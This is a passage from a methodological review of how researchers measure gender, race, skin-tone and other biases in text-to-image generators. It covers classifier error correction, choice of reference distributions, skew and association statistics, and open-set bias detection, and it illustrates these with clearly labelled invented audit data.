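2. Generate ten images per prompt with each of three systems, 2,040 in all.
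3. Use a VQA model to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes the person in it.
4. Group the lists by similarity into 24 clusters, by repeatedly merging the groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups.
5. Generate images for 146 occupations, find the nearest cluster for each, and compare how the occupations are spread over the clusters.

The method assigns each image to a cluster rather than labelling any image "woman". The prompts behind a cluster's original images indicate what the cluster looks like. One cluster consists mostly of images from prompts with "woman" or "non-binary" and "White" or "Caucasian". Because gender and ethnicity vary together, the method can detect a shortage of Black women that separate counts of women and of Black people would miss.

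The method doesn't avoid the categories entirely. To compare their results with American employment figures, Luccioni and colleagues added up all the clusters in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases, which comes close to labelling those images. The clusters also reflect the generators' stereotypes, since an image is placed in a "non-binary" cluster because it resembles what a generator draws for that word. They acknowledge that the VQA model in step 3 has biases too. The method is suited to comparing variety between systems, but it can't measure what share of the blond people in the images are women.

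A later tool, described in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024), also chooses its own grouping criteria and names them in words. For images of occupations, the direction of bias it identified matched people's judgement 72.3% of the time.

### Measuring skin tone

Cho and colleagues measure skin tone instead of race because race is a social and political category that nobody can reliably infer from a face. Luo and colleagues object that people perceive race from much more than skin colour, and that a tone scale can't distinguish East Asian from South Asian faces. Both points are sound reasons to measure skin tone and race separately.

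A colour reading from a generated face goes through roughly these steps, although the order varies.

**Masking the face.** Software marks points on the face (468 in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*) and uses them to outline the skin. It excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and extends the outline upwards to include the forehead.

Some studies correct for lighting when measuring skin tone, because image generators tend to produce warm, cinematic light that changes the colour of every pixel. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* treats the brightest background pixels as white and adjusts the colours of the whole picture to match. This calculation has to exclude the face, or the software would treat brown skin that fills the frame as a colour cast and remove it. Cho and colleagues instead use a neural network, TRUST, that estimates the light in the scene and the skin's own colour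 separately.

**Finding a representative colour.** The next step is to convert the colours to CIELAB, a system designed so that equal distances look about equally different. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. To limit the effect of shine and shadow, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* sorts the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour, then averages as many of the largest groups as it takes to cover at least 36% of the skin.

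**Calculating the angle.** The individual typology angle, which Cho and colleagues use, combines lightness and yellowness:

angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an angle of about 40 degrees, and darker skin with L* = 40 and the same b* has an angle of about −29 degrees. Lighting also affects the angle. If a warm lamp raises b* from 18 to 25 on the lighter face, the angle drops to 31 degrees, and the face counts as darker although L* hasn't changed.

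**Matching to a scale.** Cho and colleagues pick the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk published in 2022 to cover the full range of human skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* finds the closest colour sample directly, without using the angle, on the Monk scale and two others. One of those is the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. It was developed on mostly white populations, so it separates light tones better than dark ones. An image can't show whether someone burns or tans, so a Fitzpatrick type assigned from one is only a colour match.

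Even careful measurements of skin tone are rough. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background moved the apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. It also found that generated women often wear blush, which lies on the skin that the mask keeps and makes the measured tone darker. A generated face, unlike a photographed one, has no real skin to compare with the measurement, so the best check is whether people looking at the picture would choose the same tone.

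### When the labeller shares the bias

Random labelling errors mostly make a result less clear, but a labeller that has learned the correlation being tested can distort the result more seriously. Nearly all the blond people in CelebA are women, so a gender classifier trained on it can learn to treat blond hair as evidence that someone is a woman. It would then label some blond men as women and exaggerate the measured link between blond hair and women.

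Kim and colleagues mention this as a possible consequence of such data, but their classifier predicted hair colour, not gender. Nam and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The classifier they used on their generated faces was wrong about blond men roughly five times as often as about blond women.

Errors in classifying hair colour can also distort a gender count. An auditor might use a hair-colour classifier to discard images that lack the blond hair specified in the prompt. Suppose 200 images show 180 blond women and 20 blond men, and the classifier labels 90% of the women as blond but only 38% of the men, which is about the rate Kim and colleagues found for the blond faces tied to "man". Filtering would leave 162 women and about 8 men, raising the share of women from 90% to more than 95%.

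### Correcting a count for labelling errors

If the error rates are known, the count can be corrected. Call the share of women whom the classifier labels as women its sensitivity, and the share of men whom it labels as men its specificity. The observed share of women then has two parts, the women it got right and the men it got wrong:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

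Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The invented audit of hair colour labelled 90% of people with blond hair as women, compared with 45% of people with black hair. Suppose those labels came from a classifier with the error rates below, which are also invented.

| Prompt (invented data) | Observed women | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
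|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 90% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 90.9% |
| Black hair | 45% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 39.8% |
| Blond hair, if the classifier often mislabels blond men | 90% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 86.2% |

In the first row the correction raises the share of women, although the classifier is much worse on men. Those images show about ten times as many women as men, so the 2% of women it misses outnumber the 10% of men it mislabels. With a specificity of 0.60, the mislabelled men would outnumber the missed women, and the correction would lower the share of women. About 11 of the 180 images labelled "woman" would show men.

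The correction also changes the gap between blond and black hair, which is 45 points before correction. If the error rates are the same for both colours, the true gap is 51 points, because equal errors shrink every difference by the same factor, here 0.98 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.88. Such errors can hide a correlation but not create one. If the classifier mislabels blond men more often than black-haired men, as in the last row, the true gap is 46 points.

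*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of how emotion words in a prompt change the faces, relies on similar reasoning. Its classifier for attractiveness was wrong on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones. The study argues that these errors can't by themselves explain a gap of 13.9 points between angry and neutral faces, since they would have to change with the emotion. That holds as long as the mix of women and men stays the same, because an emotion word that produces more female faces also leads to more errors.

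### How accurate classifiers still mislead

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023), Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung tested how far labelling errors distort real measurements. They paid crowdworkers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs and followed a similar process for about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion. They used these labels as the true share of images with each attribute, then had classifiers estimate the same shares.

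One classifier was about 97% accurate on average. It estimated that 61.0% of the images from the first GAN, StyleGAN2, showed women, when the true share was 64.2%. Teo and colleagues report this error as 4.98% of the true share, which is about three percentage points. A weaker classifier, with an average accuracy of 86%, estimated 53.2%, which made a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

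Their results for Stable Diffusion show that even an accurate classifier can overcount a small group. For "a photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the images showed women, but CLIP, which had an average accuracy of 98.7%, labelled 20.3% as women. It mislabelled only 2.5% of men, but there were so many more men than women that these errors inflated the count of women by almost a tenth.

Teo and colleagues propose a remedy called CLEAM, which applies the formula above to the average over many batches of images. It moved the StyleGAN2 estimate from 61.0% to 63.8% and the Stable Diffusion estimate from 20.3% to 18.7%. Across four neutral prompts for Stable Diffusion, the average relative error fell from 5.75% to 0.44%.

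They also warn that some published improvements in fairness, including one of 2.35%, are smaller than the errors they measured. These errors make such figures inexact, but they aren't enough reason to dismiss the improvements, because a classifier that makes the same errors on both of the generators being compared will usually still rank them correctly.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on real photographs and found that they also applied well to generated faces, but those faces were ordinary portraits that resembled the photographs. Error rates for a whole collection are a poor estimate of the rates for blond men, who may appear in only a few of every thousand images. An auditor can obtain more images of blond men by using the prompt "a man with blond hair" and checking each result by hand, though men generated this way may look more typically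 masculine than those who appear when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

Checking a classifier on only a few images leaves its error rates uncertain. If the classifier in the invented audit was right on 30 of 50 blond men, its specificity could plausibly be between 46% and 72%, and the corrected share of women between 82% and 89%. That range leaves out the uncertainty from having only 200 images, which the correction magnifies. Even if the specificity is exactly 60%, the original interval of 85.1% to 93.4% widens to 77.8% to 92.1%. The formula can also give impossible values. If a classifier with a specificity of 90% labels 5% of images as women, the corrected share is below zero, a sign that the error rates don't fit those images or that the sample is too small.

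### Can anyone read gender or race from a picture?

Many researchers object to labelling people in images by attributes such as gender and ethnicity. Neither is visible, so software that assigns them from a face will misclassify some people and reinforce the idea that women and men have to look a certain way. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) acknowledges in a footnote that classifying gender by appearance perpetuates stereotypes, but still uses this method to label images in bulk. Luccioni and colleagues add that fixed categories in a data set carry over into the models that others train on it.

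The usual reply is that a depicted person has only an appearance, so a label can't misgender anyone, and that the harm under study comes from what viewers see. If a thousand pictures of blond people all look like women to the public, the labels should record that. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* takes this approach. It calls judging identity from appearance inherently impossible and labels only perceived gender and race in generated videos.

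Saying that the labels record only perceived attributes answers the objection that they are false, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that they are stereotyped. An annotator who goes by long hair and make-up will count a long-haired man as a woman, and the audit will then partly measure hairstyles. The labels may also depend on who the annotators are. Luo and colleagues chose annotators of several nationalities and ethnic backgrounds, but ten people are too few to show whether, for example, Malaysian and American viewers see the same picture differently. An auditor can at least publish who the annotators were and what they were told to look for.

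### What binary labels miss

Most studies label people only as women or men. Cho et al. and Luo et al. give the same reason, that neither people nor software can reliably recognise a wider range of genders from a picture. An audit with two labels therefore can't show whether a generator ever depicts non-binary people.

Using only two gender labels also hides ambiguity. A generator that draws a hundred androgynous faces and one that draws fifty obvious women and fifty obvious men can both score 50% women, though the two sets would look very different to a viewer. Some procedures make this worse by pushing doubtful images into one category or the other. In the pipeline of Luo and colleagues, the software asks again when the model answers "unknown", and it drops an image only if the model keeps failing to answer.

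A label for "unclear" avoids this with little downside. Suppose annotators looking at another invented set of 200 blond people see 170 women, 12 men and 18 people they can't place. Women then make up 85% of all images, 93% of those with a clear label, or 94% of all images if every unclear person is counted as a woman. All three percentages show the skew, but someone who saw only the 93% would not know that annotators couldn't place almost one person in ten.

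## Choosing a reference and calculating the bias

In the invented audit of hair colour, 90% of the images of blond people showed women. To call that figure biased, an auditor has to compare it with another figure, and researchers disagree about which one to use. The set of shares chosen for the comparison is called the reference distribution, and the gap between the generated images and the reference is the skew. An auditor may also want to know whether hair colour affects the gender of the people shown. The change in the shares when one part of the prompt changes is called the association.

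There is no standard way to choose a reference or calculate the bias. Wu and colleagues list more than a dozen measures in their survey, so bias scores from two papers may not be comparable.

### What to compare the images with

The simplest reference gives every category an equal share. It needs no outside data and keeps the inequalities of the present job market out of the target. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) uses it for attributes as different as gender and the colour of trains. But the target depends on how the auditor draws the categories. With four racial groups, the target for each is 25% of the images. If the auditor splits one group in two, the target for each drops to 20%. Equal shares also make little sense for age, since few people would expect pictures of surgeons to include as many children as adults.

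Population and labour figures allow researchers to compare the images with the real world. Someone who asks for a hundred nurses may reasonably expect roughly the mix found in hospitals. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, prompted three models with occupations, American places and surnames, because the US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of each. Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from these national figures. However, they often showed Asian people, who, the researchers note, would make up a much larger share of a worldwide reference.

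Images that accurately reflect an unequal society can help keep it unequal. Mucher and colleagues don't recommend demographic accuracy as the goal. They give the example of American lawyers, about 5% of whom are Black. A school district might want images that match its own population, or it might want pupils to see a higher share of Black lawyers than there is now.

Reference figures can be rough. No worldwide statistics on race exist, so *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* assigned most countries' entire populations to a single racial group and used census data for racially mixed countries such as the United States. Someone auditing hair colour may find no usable figure, partly because many people dye their hair.

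Using the training data as the reference separates what a model inherited from what it added. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines the bias of the data and of the output in the same way, as the attribute's share minus its share in an ideal distribution:

B(data) = P(data) − P(ideal)

B(generated) = P(generated) − P(ideal)

Subtracting the data's bias from the model's bias cancels the ideal and leaves P(generated) − P(data). People who disagree about the ideal can still agree on how much the model's output differs from its data. However, a model that faithfully copies stereotyped data scores zero. Developers of commercial models also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't use it as a reference.

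The model's own output for a neutral prompt can serve as the reference. It is always available, and comparing against it isolates the effect of a word. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compared images for each emotion with images of "a person" with no emotion specified. Across its eight models, "disgusted" raised the share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4%. But the neutral output can itself be strongly skewed. One of those models, SANA, drew women in 95.1% of its neutral images, so no word could raise that share by more than five points, and a word that left it unchanged would count as unbiased despite this skew. The neutral wording matters too, as the gap between "someone" and "a human being" in GPT Image 1.5 showed.

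No calculation can settle which of these is right. Some methods for correcting bias let the user choose the target. *FairT2I* (2025) accepts equal shares or employment statistics as the target, and *FairGen* (2024) tested 50/50 and 20/80 splits between men and women.

### How the reference changes the verdict

Luccioni and colleagues sorted 146 occupations into fifths by the share of American workers in each who are women, then compared those shares with the images. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 below are the shares of images in clusters associated with "woman", which only approximate the shares of women.

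| Occupations, by share of women | US workers | Images | Gap from 50% | Gap from US workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | −41.5 points | +1.0 |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | −34.8 points | −11.3 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | −17.8 points | −14.9 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | +4.3 points | −14.1 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | +33.0 points | −3.8 |

The lowest fifth is the most biased group when compared with equal shares, but it matches the labour figures almost exactly. The fourth fifth is nearly balanced by the first measure and among the worst by the second. An auditor who reported only one of these columns would lead a developer to fix occupations that show little bias in the other.

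A German comparison had a similar outcome. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found that five models' images of technical and engineering jobs showed 74% men for English prompts and 66% for German ones. Both shares are well above half, but four of the five models showed a smaller male majority than German employment statistics do. The official job sectors only loosely match the prompts. The German prompts also included explicitly feminine job titles, which may have lowered the 66% figure if they were included in the average.

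A finding is much harder to dismiss if it holds under different references. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the excess of White faces from Western models shrank when the reference changed from the world to the United States and Europe. But the excess of people aged 20 to 39, who made up over 80% of the faces from six of the eight models, remained under every reference.

The bias in the invented blond images also depends on the reference. Their 90% share of women is 40 percentage points above an equal split. But if the training photographs had the same mix as the blond celebrities in CelebA, about 94% of whom are women, the images would be four points below the training share.

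### Measures of skew

The total variation distance adds up the gaps between the images and the reference over all categories and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

For blond hair and a reference of equal shares, the bias is ½ · (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.40. This means that 40% of the images, or 80 of the 200, would have to show a man instead of a woman to match the reference.

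Several papers use the mean absolute deviation, which divides the same sum by the number of categories. This also gives 0.40 with two categories, but with four it gives half the total variation distance, so a model's scores for gender and race are not on the same scale. *FairGen* uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of shares, which is 0.57 against equal shares and 0.14 against its target of 80% women.

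Entropy measures how unpredictable the category is:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ K for K categories, when all shares are equal, and it is zero when every image shows the same category. Dividing the entropy by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. The blond images have an entropy of 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, so they score 0.53. D'Incà and colleagues and *When Cars Have Stereotypes* both use this score.

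| Prompt (invented data) | Women | Distance from equal shares | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 90% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Black hair | 45% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Brown hair | 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Grey hair | 30% | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The entropy score makes moderate skews look small. The gender split for grey hair is half as far from equal as the split for blond hair, but its entropy score is less than a quarter as large. A reader who saw only grey hair's score of 0.12 would probably not guess that men outnumber women by more than two to one. Neither measure shows the direction of the skew, since 90% men would score the same as 90% women.

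Unused categories raise the entropy score. If the auditor added the label "unclear" and none of the 200 blond images fitted it, the maximum entropy would rise to log₂ 3 and the score would rise from 0.53 to 0.70, even though the images had not changed. This matters when a language model generates the list of categories, as in *OpenBias*.

When the reference isn't equal shares, some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(i) · log(Q(i)/P(i)), where Q(i) is group i's share in the reference and P(i) is its share in the generated images. This is infinite if the model never generates a group that the reference includes. SANA produced no Black faces in 1,000 neutral images, so *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also reports measures that can't exceed 1, including the total variation distance.

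Chance inflates all these measures in small samples. Klassert and colleagues generated four images per prompt and found a mean absolute deviation of 0.195 for gender in DALL-E 3, the lowest of their five models. With four images, a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.19 by chance. If they scored each prompt separately, DALL-E 3 may have had almost no real skew. Their random baseline assumes that the shares vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the standard deviation for four images is 0.25.

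### Comparing blond with the neutral prompt

The prompt "A photo of a person" produced 100 women in 200 images. The simplest comparison with the blond images is the difference in the share of women, which is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 32 to 48.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds that an image shows a woman are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for blond hair and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the neutral prompt, so the odds ratio is 9, with an interval of about 5 to 15. The blond images show 1.8 times as many women as the neutral ones and one fifth as many men, so an odds ratio of 9 doesn't mean nine times as many women.

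Odds ratios are useful when shares are close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 59% women and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the second makes men ten times rarer. The odds ratios are 1.4 and 11. However, odds ratios are unstable in this range because a few images can change them greatly. If ten of the 20 blond "men" were mislabelled women, the difference would grow from 40 points to 45, while the odds ratio would more than double, to 19. Printing the two shares next to any odds ratio is safest.

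*When Cars Have Stereotypes* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare prompts. The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two sets of shares, minus the mean of their separate entropies. For blond hair and the neutral prompt, it is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits. It stays finite when a category is missing, but few readers will know how large a difference 0.15 bits is.

### Association across the four colours

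Cramér's V summarises how strongly gender depends on hair colour over the whole table. The four hair prompts produced 440 women in 800 images, or 55%. If colour made no difference, each colour would have about 110 women and 90 men. The chi-square statistic adds up the departures from those expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 157.6

V = √(χ² / (N · m)) = √(157.6 / 800) = 0.44

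Here N is the number of images, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when the share of women is the same for every colour, and 1 when colour fully determines gender.

Mutual information measures the same dependence by how much knowing the hair colour reduces uncertainty about gender. The entropy of gender is 0.993 bits across all 800 images and averages 0.834 bits within a single hair colour. The difference is 0.16 bits, or about 16% of the original uncertainty.

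Both figures depend on which colours the auditor included. With only black and brown, V would be 0.10, and with only blond and grey it would be 0.61. Chance also inflates them. If gender didn't depend on colour, 200 images per colour would still give an average V of about 0.06, and 20 images per colour would give about 0.18.

### Why skew and association differ

Suppose a model draws 90% women for every hair colour. Each colour has an entropy score of 0.53, the same as blond in the invented audit, but V and mutual information are both zero. The model overproduces women regardless of hair colour. An auditor who tested only "blond" would wrongly conclude that the model links blond hair with women.

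If there are two categories and each prompt has the same number of images, the average skew of the separate prompts equals the skew of the pooled images plus the mutual information, with skew measured by entropy.

| Model (invented data) | Average skew per colour | Skew of pooled images | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four colours in the audit | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 90% women for every colour | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
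| 90% women for two colours, 10% for two | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

Almost all the skew in the audit comes from differences between the colours. In the second row, all of it comes from a general preference for women, and making men more likely for every prompt would correct it. The same correction would upset the third model's even overall balance without removing the link between gender and hair colour.

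### Association without labels

Some associations are hard to count. For example, people can't label a picture of an insect "male" or reliably judge whether it is "unpleasant". *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares images directly instead. Its Text-to-Image Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words such as "career" and "man".

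Applied to hair colour, the test would work like this:

1. Generate images for "a person with blond hair" and "a person with black hair".
2. Generate images for versions of both prompts with "woman" and with "man" in place of "person".
3. Use CLIP to turn every image into a list of numbers, and measure the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their lists.
4. For each neutral blond image, take its average similarity to the blond women and subtract its average similarity to the blond men. Do the same for black hair.
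5. Subtract the black-hair average from the blond average.

A positive result would mean that the neutral blond images resemble women more, relative to men, than the neutral black-haired images do. If both sets of images skewed equally towards women, the result would be zero, so the test measures the association between hair colour and gender rather than an overall skew towards women.

The raw differences are tiny, so Wang and colleagues divide them by the pooled standard deviation of the individual images' scores. The result is an effect size called Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To get a p-value, they use a permutation test, in which they combine the two groups, split them at random 1,000 times, and count how often a random split produces a larger difference than the real one.

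They ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten images per prompt. A positive d means the concept named first was closer to the attribute named first.

| Concepts | Attributes | Effect size d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
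| Light and dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| Straight and gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Judaism and Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| Science and arts | Male, female | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| Career and family | Male, female | 0.64 | below 0.001 |

The model linked straight people with pleasant images and careers with men, as people do in the human tests. It also linked dark skin with pleasant images, the reverse of the usual human result. Of the four findings with p-values below 0.05, this last one is the least secure, because a cautious threshold for eight tests is 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

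Human judgements support the method only in part. Wang and colleagues had three students view 20 neutral images per concept and choose the closer attribute. The students' choices and the test's scores ranked the concepts similarly (a rank correlation of 0.55). But the test found almost no bias for science and arts, although the students chose "male" for 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images. That gap was wider than the one for career (75%) and family (40%).

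One reason may be that CLIP responds to telescopes and easels as well as to people. An effect size also can't be converted into a share of images. For blond hair and gender, where labelling is feasible, a count is easier to interpret and check.

### Measuring bias in general

In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) wanted measures that don't require choosing an attribute. They run a captioning model over the images, extract words for objects and actions from the captions, and calculate three scores.

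Distribution bias measures whether a few words dominate. To calculate it, researchers count how often each word occurs, sort the counts, rescale them from 0 to 1 and measure the area under the resulting curve. If "man" appears a thousand times and every other word ten times, the area is small. An even spread gives a large area, so a higher raw score means less bias.

Jaccard hallucination compares the words in the prompt with those in the caption. It is one minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. If the prompt "a picture of an apple" produces an image of an apple hanging from a tree, the words counted are "apple" and "tree". Only "apple" appears in both, so the score is 0.5. The score also rises when the image leaves out something the prompt asked for.

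Generative miss rate is the average probability, according to CLIP, that an image does not match its prompt. A high rate is not necessarily a fault. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which applies the same scores more widely, notes that a model trained for one art style may have a higher rate by design.

To check the scores, Vice and colleagues deliberately biased two copies of each of four models towards McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola, one copy more strongly than the other. On prompts that mentioned burgers, coffee or drinks, all three scores worsened as the bias increased. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distribution score fell from 12.1 in the original model to 4.3 in the less biased copy and 3.7 in the more biased one. Hallucination rose from 0.73 to 0.85 and 0.91, and the miss rate rose from 1% to 8% and 24%.

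The distribution score showed no trend on general prompts, only 2.4% of which mentioned such products. The most heavily biased copy of the DeepFloyd-IF model had the most even distribution of all twelve, although its miss rate had risen from 0.4% to 51%. Vice and colleagues say that the original models were already biased towards men, so the copies were biased in a different direction. Another possible explanation is that a model can spread its objects evenly by ignoring its prompts.

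These scores would help little in the invented audit. If every prompt contains "person" and every caption contains "woman" or "man", the hallucination score is the same whether 90% or 50% of the images show women, because each caption adds one word either way. An auditor can use the scores to find a model that adds or omits a great deal, but still has to look at the words to learn what the bias is.

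### What averages hide

Opposite biases cancel when results are pooled, as in one of the occupation lists that Plitsis and colleagues tested. The four invented hair colours together produced 55% women, but the shares for individual colours ranged from 30% to 90%. D'Incà and colleagues found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion XL's images of motorcycles, which often showed a single type for each caption but different types across captions.

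*Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* averages absolute differences so that opposite differences don't cancel out. If skirts appear 30 points more often on women and suits 30 points more often on men, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 30. But absolute values also make random variation look like bias, because a chance difference in either direction raises the average.

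Averaging over attributes can dilute a strong result. For gender, the divergence between blond hair and the neutral prompt is 0.15 bits, but if 19 other attributes showed no change, the average over all 20 would be only 0.007. A single score can also hide differences between models' faults. Mucher and colleagues measured almost the same average distance from census figures for Flux Schnell (0.310) and Imagen 4 Fast (0.312), but Imagen overrepresented White people more and drew lighter, more uniform skin tones.

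A combination of attributes can be missing even when each attribute looks acceptable on its own. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* counted young Black women, who by its estimate make up about 5.3% of the world's population, among 1,000 neutral faces per model. Four of the eight models generated none, but those four generated hardly any Black people at all, so counting race alone would have revealed the problem.

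Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a better example. Young people made up 97.4% of its faces, women 17.2% and Black people 13.9%. If the three attributes were independent, young Black women would make up 2.3% of faces, the product of those shares. They made up 0.6%, or six faces where 23 would be expected. Wan2.1 also produced fewer young Black women than independence would predict (6.4% instead of 9.3%), even though their share exceeded the world figure. The paper reports shortfalls for Flux (1.9% instead of 2.5%) and Qwen-Image (1.7% instead of 2.1%) too, but these involve so few faces that chance could explain both.

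Measuring combinations of attributes requires many more images. Two genders, four racial groups and three age groups make 24 combinations, so 1,000 images provide about 42 per combination on average, and far fewer for rare ones.

### False alarms from testing many attributes

When no link exists, a test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty. An auditor who checks 100 attributes that have no real link with hair colour should expect about five false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

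The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The four hair colours in the invented example form six pairs, so the threshold drops to 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The ten-point difference between black and brown has a p-value of 0.046, so it no longer passes, but the differences for the other five pairs still do. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 93.8% of the emotion words' effects remained significant after this correction, so false alarms can't explain that paper's main result.

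Bonferroni is strict, and with hundreds of attributes it will miss real but modest links. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 · k divided by the number of tests, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. The difference between black and brown ranks sixth of six, so its p-value only needs to be below 0.05, and the procedure accepts it. Auditors should choose between the two methods before they see the results, based on whether a false alarm or a missed bias would do more harm.

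Neither correction adjusts the estimated size of an effect found by searching. The largest of a hundred measured differences is probably larger than its true value, because it ranked first partly by chance. Generating new images for the same prompts and measuring the difference again gives a fairer estimate.

### What a result should report

A reader should be able to recalculate any score and compare the images with a different reference. For each finding, that takes:

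- the count for every prompt, such as 180 women in 200 blond images, with an interval and the number of wordings it covers
- the reference, the reason for choosing it, and its date and country if it comes from statistics
- the direction and size of the gap in percentage points, next to any odds ratio or entropy score
- the formula and the full list of categories, including unused ones and "unclear"
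- the shares for comparison prompts, such as 45% women for black hair and 50% for "a photo of a person"
- the number of attributes and combinations tested, including those that showed nothing, and the correction applied
- whether the auditor chose the attribute in advance or found it by searching, and the result from new images if it came from a search

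## Finding correlations nobody thought to check

An auditor who suspects that a model links blond hair with women can count the women in its images, but won't learn from that count that the model also tends to draw trains as yellow. Open-set detection means looking for biases without a list of attributes fixed in advance. Researchers do this by describing what keeps turning up in the images, by having a language model guess what the generator might fill in, or by searching for prompts whose images are unusually alike or lopsided. Some of the candidates these methods produce turn out to be chance, labelling errors or features that the prompt actually implies.

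### Captioning the images and counting the words

Kim and colleagues built Bias-to-Text to explain the mistakes of image classifiers, then adapted it to image generators. It starts from the images, so nobody has to guess beforehand what might be in them:

1. Generate images for one prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse".
2. Run a captioning model over them to get a short description of each.
3. Extract the words and phrases that recur in the captions. The keyword software keeps up to 20, none longer than three words.
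4. Test each keyword against the images with the SD score, named after Stable Diffusion.

The SD score uses the image generator itself:

SD score(a; y) = average over images x of ‖score(x; a) − score(x; y)‖

Here y is the prompt, a is the keyword, and score(x; y) is the direction in which the generator would change image x to make it fit y better. This direction is the network's noise prediction, rescaled and with its sign reversed. The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two directions.

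Suppose every picture of a nurse already contains a stethoscope. The network has little to add to make such a picture fit the word "stethoscope", so it should compute much the same changes for that word as for "nurse". The difference between the two sets of changes is then small, which gives a low SD score. "Motorcycle" would require different changes and score high. A low score therefore means that the attribute is already present, which is easy to misread because most bias scores rise with the bias.

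This is how Kim and colleagues found the stethoscopes on nurses and the hats on construction workers mentioned earlier. The only evidence for the SD score is examples like these. The classifier version, which scores keywords with CLIP, has firmer support. For one class of bird photographs, a keyword's score correlated at −0.95 with the classifier's accuracy on images matching that keyword.

The score doesn't depend on the captioning model, so it can filter out words the captioner made up. But only words that appear in the captions get a score. If the captioner avoids mentioning gender, as several recent models do, "woman" might never become a keyword. The generator's associations could also distort the score. If the generator treats "nurse" and "woman" as near-synonyms, it might produce similar changes for both words even on a picture of a male nurse.

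A person still has to separate the intended keywords from the unintended ones. Images for "blond" will produce both "blond" and "woman" as keywords, and both should score low. The user asked only for "blond", but the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two. A uniform on a nurse is harder to classify, since many people would say the prompt implies it. Kim and colleagues say human monitoring is necessary because bias is subjective.

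Keywords are also poor at revealing what is missing from the images. If a thousand pictures include no nurses over 50, hardly any caption will mention their absence. The captioner also has to suit the subject. The default captioner, trained mostly on natural images, described a chest X-ray as a "broken nose".

### Having a language model propose the biases

OpenBias, by D'Incà and colleagues, starts from the text. It takes captions that people wrote for real photographs and uses them as prompts:

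1. A language model, Llama 2, reads each caption and proposes possible biases, each with a set of classes and a question. For "A picture of a doctor", one proposal is gender, with the classes "male" and "female" and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?"
2. A filter removes whatever the caption already settles. The language model judges whether the caption answers the question, and a search with the word database ConceptNet discards captions that contain one of the classes or a synonym. "An image of a large dog" therefore drops out of any test of dog size.
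3. The software merges proposals that share at least 75% of their classes and drops any with fewer than 30 captions.
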